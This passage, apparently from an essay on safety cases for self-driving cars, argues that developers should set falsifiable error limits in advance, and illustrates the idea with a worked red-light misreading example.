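A more promising remedy is to make the developer state in advance what would prove each claim wrong. In the red-light case, the developer allowed 5 misread red lights per million. If the fleet meets 10 million red lights and misreads 90, the rate is 9 per million and the claim is false. The developer then has to fix the fault, restrict the cars or defend a weaker claim to the regulator. Without such a limit, the developer can attribute each new violation to unusual circumstances and leave the safety case unchanged.
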